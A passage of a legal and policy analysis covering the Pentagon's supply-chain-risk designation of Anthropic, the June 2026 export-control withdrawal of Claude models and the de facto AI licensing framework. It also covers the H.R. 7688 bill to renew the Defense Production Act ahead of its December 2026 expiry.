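Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. The statute normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth used a shortened procedure for urgent cases. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered Anthropic's petition, although they said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions". They were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's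 AI purchases during an active military conflict.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

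The rulings differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

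The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item on the list. But judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and sabotage is plainly hostile. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered deliberate subversion through deception. She objected that the majority's reading automatically makes a contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own statements about the law conflict with the majority's dictionary definitions.

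Henderson probably has the better argument, since a buyer can refuse terms that a supplier states openly. The wording also cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Lin had accepted both claims based on largely the same events.

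The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defense work. Lin's decision, still in effect that day, prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban and protects contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

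#### Exclusion as a substitute for an order

Exclusion could not give Hegseth Claude without the two limits, as he had asked for in February. An order under the Defense Production Act might have, if the courts had upheld it. But the threat of exclusion can put more financial pressure on a company than the Act's $10,000 maximum fine. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. That estimate includes the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, so the section 4713 designation alone would cost less, but probably still far more than the fine.

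Other AI developers now have to consider this when they negotiate with the Pentagon. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, a defense secretary who wants a developer to drop its limits can threaten to exclude it, whether or not Congress has renewed the Act.

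### The June 2026 order and the export controls

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, argues that the government now has a licensing system for advanced AI models in practice, although no law created one. The administration combined a voluntary program with an export-control action that gave companies a strong reason to join.

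Trump signed the order behind the program on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes the order as narrower than many in Washington had expected.

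On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5.

A ban on foreign users can force a company to withdraw a model from everyone. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses might not be enough. A company with millions of customers cannot quickly check all their nationalities.

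Anthropic could have questioned whether the export rules applied. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has previously treated access to computing over the internet as a service rather than an export of the underlying software or hardware. The government could reply that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking those answers more easily than it would justify banning every foreign user.

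Two weeks after Commerce acted, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company did so under pressure from the administration. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

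"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on companies. A developer that had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market would find it hard to refuse early access. But under a real licensing law, applicants normally know what standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it provides any of this. The government may therefore have gained much of the power of a licensing system without its usual limits.

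The reporting requirement that Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act in 2023 did not allow the government to block the release of an AI model. Trump's Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market, and it did not need Congress to renew that law first.

### Findings, notice to Congress and end dates

The table compares these tools with a rated order, the Defense Production Act's most common command.

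| Tool | Who makes the finding | What Congress is told | What would end the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for a military program | Defense secretary, in writing | No notice of individual orders | Expiry on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Voluntary agreement, section 708 | President, then attorney general | A copy of the agreement | Repeal; each agreement also has a five-year limit |
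| Supply-chain designation, section 3252 | Defense secretary, in writing | Notice with reasons and alternatives considered | Repeal |
| Supply-chain designation, section 4713 | Head of the agency, in writing | Notice to committees | Expiry on 31 December 2033, or repeal |
| Export controls | Commerce, under a broad statutory policy | An annual report | Repeal |
| June 2026 voluntary framework | Nobody | No published text | A new presidential order |

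The supply-chain laws require more explanation for each decision than the priorities power does. The Pentagon does not tell Congress about each rated order, whereas Hegseth had to justify a single designation in writing and notify several committees. Those requirements helped Anthropic in California because Lin could compare the letters with the statute and find them deficient, which an expiry date alone would not have let her do.

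The powers that do not expire with the Act involved Congress less. The committees received letters at about the time Hegseth made the designation, and he did not need their consent. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes how more than 30 former defense officials and technology policy experts asked Congress to investigate the designation threat. Congress could hold hearings or restrict the Pentagon's spending at any time, but no deadline forced it to respond.

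Export controls have the weakest procedural checks of the laws in the table. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual public comment rules and from ordinary court review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but it generally cannot win by showing that the decision was poorly reasoned. Poor reasoning was one of the grounds Lin used against the section 3252 designation.

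Congress chose these different end dates, some of them in the same bill. The 2018 defense authorization act renewed the Defense Production Act for six years. It also made the section 3252 power permanent, which originally had an end date, and included the new export-control law, which has no end date. A member who wanted regular votes on all these powers over technology companies would have had to object to the other two parts of the bill.

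An expiry date on export controls might not have made much difference. The previous export-control statute lapsed in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). President George H. W. Bush used a similar substitute for the Defense Production Act during the Gulf War. Such substitutions may be harder after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against the tariffs Trump imposed under IEEPA, although export controls fit that law's purpose much better than tariffs did.

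Of the tools in the table, only a rated order can make an unwilling company put the Pentagon ahead of its other customers. The permanent laws on seizing factories go further, but they are poorly suited to cloud computing and AI models. Losing Title I would therefore make it harder for a president to get a company's product.

A president who mainly wants to oversee AI developers would lose less from a lapse. Commerce could not use section 705 during that time to demand a report on a company's safety tests, but officials could still ask the company for early access to its next model. The company would know that Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

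## The 2026 renewal bill and the December 2026 deadline

A bill to renew the Act for about five years has been ready for a House vote since April 2026. H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would rewrite much of Title III, which covers loans, purchases and subsidies. It would make much smaller changes to the power to command companies, and some of the bill's changes would help the government in a dispute like the one with Anthropic. As of 7 December 2026, Congress has not enacted the bill, and the existing powers are due to expire on 11 December.

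Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on 25 February with two other Republicans and two Democrats. Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum only the day before, so the sponsors almost certainly wrote the bill without that dispute in mind.

The sponsors wanted the Act to run until 30 September 2031. Their bill changes only the year in the sunset clause, from "2026" to "2031". Congress has since moved the 2026 expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, so passing the same text now would extend the Act to 11 December 2031. Both 2031 dates fall after President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he would not face another scheduled renewal vote.

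### What the bill would change

The table lists the changes that matter most for AI companies, using the Act's current section numbers. (The bill would renumber Title III as Title II and Title VII as Title III.)

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders and allocations, section 101(a) | President deems them "necessary or appropriate" | President deems them "necessary" |
| Control of a material's general civilian distribution, section 101(b) | Scarcity finding | Scarcity finding and a declared emergency; one-year limit |
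| Rules for rated orders and allocations | Agencies can amend them | Agencies can also waive them for critical technologies |
| Demands for information, section 705 | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "Necessary" |
| Maximum fine for refusing an order or a report | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Large purchases and subsidies, section 303 | Act of Congress above $50 million, but the president can waive this | Written notice above $100 million, with no waiver |
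| Lawsuits against government actions | Ordinary federal courts | D.C. Circuit only |

#### The emergency condition

The main new limit on Title I requires the president to be addressing a national emergency he has declared, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on any use of Title I. If that were right, it would be the biggest restriction on the command powers since 1953, because the Pentagon could not issue any rated order without a declared emergency.

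The bill's text is narrower. It puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), next to the scarcity finding, so the Pentagon could still send a rated order to one company for one product without an emergency.

The condition would matter more for a market-wide order, such as one reserving a share of all the AI chips in the country. Such an order would require an emergency, and the president would have to end it within a year or personally report to Congress that national defense required up to 180 more days. The government could perhaps avoid both limits by reserving computing time instead of chips, since section 101(b) would still cover only "material".

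The bill makes one change to section 101(a), the sentence that grants the command powers. It deletes "or appropriate", so the president would have to consider an order "necessary". This would be the first substantive change to that sentence since Congress added "services" in 1991. A company could argue that Congress now expected a stronger reason, but the president would still be the one who "deems" the order necessary, and courts would probably not review his judgment much more closely than they do today.

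#### Spending without an act of Congress

Most of the bill concerns money. Section 303 spending above $50 million on a single shortfall needs an act of Congress, but presidents have waived that rule "with some regularity", according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites waivers by President Biden in February 2023 and President Trump in April 2026.

H.R. 7688 would abolish both the rule and the waiver. Above $100 million, the government would have to notify the banking committees in writing, with no exceptions, but would not need their approval or have to wait 30 days. Congress similarly dropped the $50 million cap in 2009, then reversed that decision in 2014.

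On balance, the bill loosens Congress's control. To waive the rule today, a president has to rely on a declared emergency or make a finding about a severe shortfall. Under the bill, an official could spend any amount Congress had appropriated after sending a letter. The bill's supporters can say that Congress would be exchanging a veto the president can waive for a notice requirement he can't, which is a fair description of recent practice.

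The bill would also have agency officials make the findings that section 303 now requires from the president personally. It would move management of the Act's fund from the secretary of defense to the secretary of the treasury. The fund could carry over $2 billion from one year to the next, up from $750 million.

#### Government stakes in companies

The bill would also restrict government purchases of company shares, which the administration has made with Title III money. Section 303 does not expressly mention equity investments. The bill would bar the government from buying shares under that section if the purchase would give it 15 percent or more of a company, and would require officials to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. Before buying, officials would have to report that the company could not raise more equity from private investors on commercially reasonable terms.

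That last condition would make it hard to use the Act to take a stake in a leading AI developer, since private investors have been eager to buy in. The bill would still help the government, because by regulating share purchases, Congress would implicitly confirm that section 303 allows them.

#### The emerging technology subcommittee

The bill mentions AI only in connection with a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology. It would be part of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that Congress created in 2009 and which has done little since. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to cover after considering AI, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors and space.

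The bill directs the subcommittee to study how these technologies could benefit national defense, and how agencies and industries could use them to save money and close gaps in supply chains. This treats AI as a tool for improving production. A future subcommittee might study the dangers of AI models as part of their "effects" on defense, but the bill doesn't require it to. The bill also doesn't specify when the government may place orders with AI developers.

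The bill would make the White House budget director the executive director of the parent committee, a post that no president has filled. Agencies would have to send the committee a yearly list of everything they had done under the Act, "including all priority ratings", and the committee would pass these reports on to Congress, which currently gets no notice of individual rated orders. The list would have hundreds of thousands of entries and could arrive up to a year after an order was placed, so it would not stop an improper order, but it would make one harder to hide.

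### The AI amendment in committee

The Anthropic dispute came up in March, when the House Financial Services Committee considered the bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to stop the government from retaliating against AI developers that limit risky uses of their models. The committee rejected it 25 to 16.

Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk that month showed why the amendment was needed. If developers expect the government to punish them for setting limits, they will probably set fewer. A clear ban would also protect smaller companies that could not afford to sue. A renewal bill was a sensible place for it, because a president would be reluctant to veto one.

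There are reasonable arguments against the amendment. The Pentagon has to be free to stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and a developer that lost a contract for ordinary reasons could call the loss retaliation. Courts would have to decide which uses counted as risky. The amendment would also have legally protected a company's judgment about military work, while Hegseth had complained that such judgments belong to the government. A member who agreed with Liccardo could still have worried that the bill would lose its bipartisan support if the amendment were added.

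The effect of such a ban depends on which laws it covers. A ban limited to the Defense Production Act could have blocked an order under Title I but not the supply-chain designation, which Hegseth made under other statutes. Extending the ban to all federal purchasing would have protected Anthropic much better, but it would also have covered matters that other committees handle.

The committee voted 41 to 0 to send the bill to the full House, and reported it on 15 April. Forty-one members had also voted on Liccardo's amendment, so most of his supporters probably voted for the bill even though it lacked the protection they had wanted for AI developers. They could have opposed it to put pressure on the majority, but they presumably liked many of its provisions and did not have the votes to stop it.

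In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats on the banking committee, issued a joint statement on the dispute. Nobody had introduced a Senate version of H.R. 7688 by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service, so they had no matching bill to amend.

### The February threat under the bill

The emergency condition would not have stopped Hegseth, because he was threatening an order to a single company.

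Even if the Congressional Research Service were right that the condition covered all of Title I, it would have been easy to meet. Presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force, including one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The Pentagon could not have relied on just any of them, because the bill requires the president to be using the powers "to address" the emergency. But the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden cited in his AI order, might have been close enough for a model used on classified military networks. If not, Trump could have declared a new one that week. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, and Congress can end one against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto.

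H.R. 7688 does not require Congress to approve the emergency within a set time, nor does it require a separate finding that the particular order is needed to deal with the emergency. Either condition would restrain a president more than an emergency requirement alone.

Other parts of the bill would have made Anthropic's position worse. Anthropic's best arguments relied on Commerce's regulations, which list grounds for refusing an order. The bill would let the head of an agency with Title I powers "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. It does not define "relevant", so the commerce secretary could waive the refusal rules by arguing that they were slowing the Pentagon's purchase of Claude.

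Anthropic could have replied that the waiver is for "expediting" purchases, while the dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model it already had. It could also have argued that Claude might not qualify as a critical technology. The bill takes its definition of that term from the Act's section on foreign investment, which relies largely on export-control lists, so an AI model would probably need to be on one of those lists or meet another part of the definition. This requirement would give a developer little protection, since the Commerce Department, which would grant the waiver, also maintains the main list.

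The company could still have made its arguments based on the Act itself, because the bill keeps both the words "assuring such priority" and the rule on equal treatment of rated orders, and a waiver of regulations cannot remove either.

The bill would also have required companies, including Anthropic, to file any challenge to an action under the Act directly in the D.C. Circuit. This would have avoided conflicting rulings from different parts of the country and removed one stage of appeal, so a company might have gotten a final ruling sooner. But appeals courts normally decide cases on a written record, without hearing witnesses, and much of what helped Anthropic in California was evidence about how Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit is also where Anthropic lost its other case over the supply-chain designation.

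The new rule seems to apply only to suits against the government. If the government asked a trial court to enforce a rated order, a company could probably still argue there that the order was unlawful. But it would first have to refuse the order and risk prosecution. The higher maximum fine would still be trivial for a company the size of Anthropic, and the maximum prison sentence would remain one year.

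One small provision might have helped the company by requiring software bought with money appropriated under the Act to be an ordinary commercial product, unless no suitable one was available, practical to buy or more cost-effective. The requirement favors the standard version of Claude over a retrained one. But the Pentagon usually pays for AI models out of its general budget, and it would have said that a model with safeguards didn't meet its requirements.

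### The 2023 reports under the bill

The emergency condition would not have affected the reports that Biden required from AI developers, because he required them under section 705 in Title VII, not Title I. But H.R. 7688 also amends section 705, and those changes would have made the reporting requirement somewhat easier to challenge.

The bill would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the standard for demanding information, leaving only "necessary". It would also narrow the sentence on industry studies, which Commerce used as the basis for its 2024 reporting rule. The president may now obtain information "in order to perform" such studies, but under the bill the information would have to be "essential" to them.

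Commerce could probably have met the stricter test for its questions about planned training runs, computing clusters and the security of model weights, because it can't assess an industry without knowing who is in it and what they can build. For the questions about dangerous capabilities, Commerce would have needed to explain better than it did how each one related to something the government might do under the Act. The open-ended questions about any risk to national security would have been very hard to justify, since Commerce could hardly call an answer essential before deciding what to ask.

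Deleting "in his discretion" may matter as much as changing the standard, because those words give judges a reason to defer to the president. Without them, a developer could more easily ask a court to decide for itself whether the government needed a particular report.

The higher maximum fine would apply to companies that refuse to report and to officials who leak confidential answers, a modest gain for developers worried about the security of what they send. The bill would also bar the government from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, though few of the AI questions asked for any.

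The bill does not resolve the conflict between section 705's two-year phrase and the sunset clause, so a future lapse could again leave it unclear whether AI developers still had to report.

### The energy projects of 2026

In April 2026, Trump signed several written determinations that let the government spend Title III money on energy. In one, he called sufficient natural gas capacity "critical to sustaining United States defense operations". Another covered transformers, transmission lines and other parts of the electricity grid. An executive order in March had already given Energy Secretary Chris Wright wider authority to offer companies financial incentives, and a September order gave similar authority to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum.

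The money came from $1 billion that Republicans had put in their 2025 budget law for use under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes where it went. The Energy Department set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland. In October it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. Vice President JD Vance announced support for an oil refinery in Texas while campaigning there for a Republican Senate candidate. A Republican congressman in one of the closest races in the country had backed the gas pipeline.

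The projects are useful evidence for people who think the Act has become too broad. The administration justified them partly by the need to lower household energy bills, which has little to do with the military, and it was spending the money in the weeks before an election. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that experts doubted the refinery funding would lower fuel prices.

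The administration's legal position is stronger than this suggests. The Act's definition of national defense expressly includes "energy production or construction", so the president did not have to stretch it to cover a power plant. Congress also provided the money, and its only condition was a deadline of 30 September 2027. According to Roll Call, Republicans had fossil fuel projects in mind but left out further instructions in order to comply with budget rules. If the Act is too broad here, Congress is largely at fault for writing it that way.

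The link to AI is more strained because no part of the definition names computing or software. But the energy determinations suggest that a president has to write very little. Each asserted that a broad category of infrastructure was essential to national defense, and each used the waiver to avoid the spending cap. A president could quickly produce a similar page about data centers. Companies that receive subsidies also have no reason to sue, so judges seldom decide whether such a determination is adequate. A company that had been ordered to do something would be much more likely to sue.

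H.R. 7688 would have allowed the energy spending but required officials to make the ordinary findings, including that industry could not meet the need in time without help, and to notify Congress of the larger sums. It would also forbid the president from denying a company Title III support because of the energy source it uses, except when the support is for energy production. Critics of Biden's clean energy spending had wanted something similar. But the bill would broaden the definition of national defense to include public health emergencies.

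### Three views on how to renew the Act

The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favors a strong military, wants a stronger Act. Supporters of this view think American industry is too small and too slow for a long war, and they can cite the Pentagon's heavy reliance on the law. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion under the Act, more than twice the $13.1 billion that Congress had provided for all agencies since fiscal year 2020. The Congressional Research Service lists $6.8 billion of the request for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Supporters have a good reason to want a renewal of several years, because companies are unlikely to build factories for a program that might lapse every few months.

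H.R. 7688 would give them much of this and put a senior White House official in charge of coordinating the Act's use. But the arguments for a stronger Act are mostly for more money and better planning. Neither requires the power to change a software company's terms of service, and the Pentagon could get its missiles under a law that expressly denied it that power.

The Cato Institute favors narrowing or ending the Act. Grabow objects that presidents use it to subsidize the industries they favor, and the 2026 energy projects fit that objection. Letting the whole Act expire would go too far, because it would also end the priorities power. Congress could instead cut back Title III and return to a definition of national defense closer to the one it wrote in 1953. That would also make it harder to use the Act on AI, except where the government could point to a military program. Hegseth could easily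 have pointed to one, so a narrower definition would have done less to protect Anthropic than to limit Biden's reporting program.

A third group wants limits written specifically for AI, as Liccardo did. Such limits would address what happened in February, but they would protect only one industry from a problem that others share. If the government can use a defense contract to make an AI developer remove a safeguard, it can presumably do the same to a company that makes encrypted phones or medical devices.

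Congress could avoid this by writing a general rule into section 101(a) that the government may compel a company to supply what it already sells, on its regular terms, but may not make it redesign the product. The rule would affect almost none of the Pentagon's rated orders, and it would put into statute a protection that now exists only in Commerce's regulations. But General Motors and Ford made ventilators in 2020, and in a future emergency a president might need to order an unwilling company to make something new. Congress would have to write an exception for that or accept the risk. In his 2021 paper, Baker asked only that Congress say clearly which it wants, and H.R. 7688 doesn't.

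### The defense bill and the December deadline

Supporters tried to attach H.R. 7688 to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress used that annual act to renew the Defense Production Act in 2018 and December 2025. The House version of the defense bill is H.R. 8800 and the Senate's is S. 4784.

The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 on 4 June after politically charged debates about the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate's bill overlaps with H.R. 7688 on the Pentagon's direct investments in companies. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Senate's bill would limit these investments, set up an oversight board for them and require briefings. Negotiators who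 wanted to include H.R. 7688 would have to reconcile those limits with its 15 percent cap.

Negotiators who included H.R. 7688 would also have to take on a good deal unrelated to defense production. The bill changes the rules for reviewing foreign investment, including purchases of American farmland by buyers from China and three other countries. The banking committees are responsible for that subject, and the Senate committee has not produced its own version of the bill. Leaving the bill out and changing the Act's expiry date in one line would be much simpler.

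The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* includes the committee and floor documents for H.R. 8800 but no text agreed with the Senate. On 7 December, four days before the deadline, Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that Representative Salud Carbajal expected both the defense bill and a government funding bill to come out that day.

The funding bill is the other way to extend the Act. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, wrote that the most likely outcome was another stopgap funding law, formally called a continuing resolution. Senator Mike Rounds said that "Everybody's talking about a continuing resolution". The White House had reportedly suggested that the stopgap last until 31 March, while some Democrats wanted it to end in February. Negotiators had not reached a deal by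 the end of Sunday 6 December, but the Senate had scheduled a procedural vote for Monday evening on the bill it planned to use for the funding.

A stopgap funding law extends the Act only if lawmakers add a sentence to do so, as the Senate did in August. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft of that law, places the sentence among provisions on overseas food aid, disaster relief and fees for regulating toxic chemicals. There is no reason to think anyone objects to adding it again. The risk is that the bill containing it will fail over something else, which is how the Act lapsed in 2025.

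If Congress extends the Act only to February or March, H.R. 7688 will probably die before the new deadline. All unfinished bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it and take it back through committee. Democrats made their largest midterm gain in nearly 70 years in November, as Cohen notes, and the two parties will share control of the government. Liccardo's side would have more votes for an AI amendment than it had in March. It would also have more leverage, since the president would again need Congress to pass legislation within weeks to keep the Act's powers.
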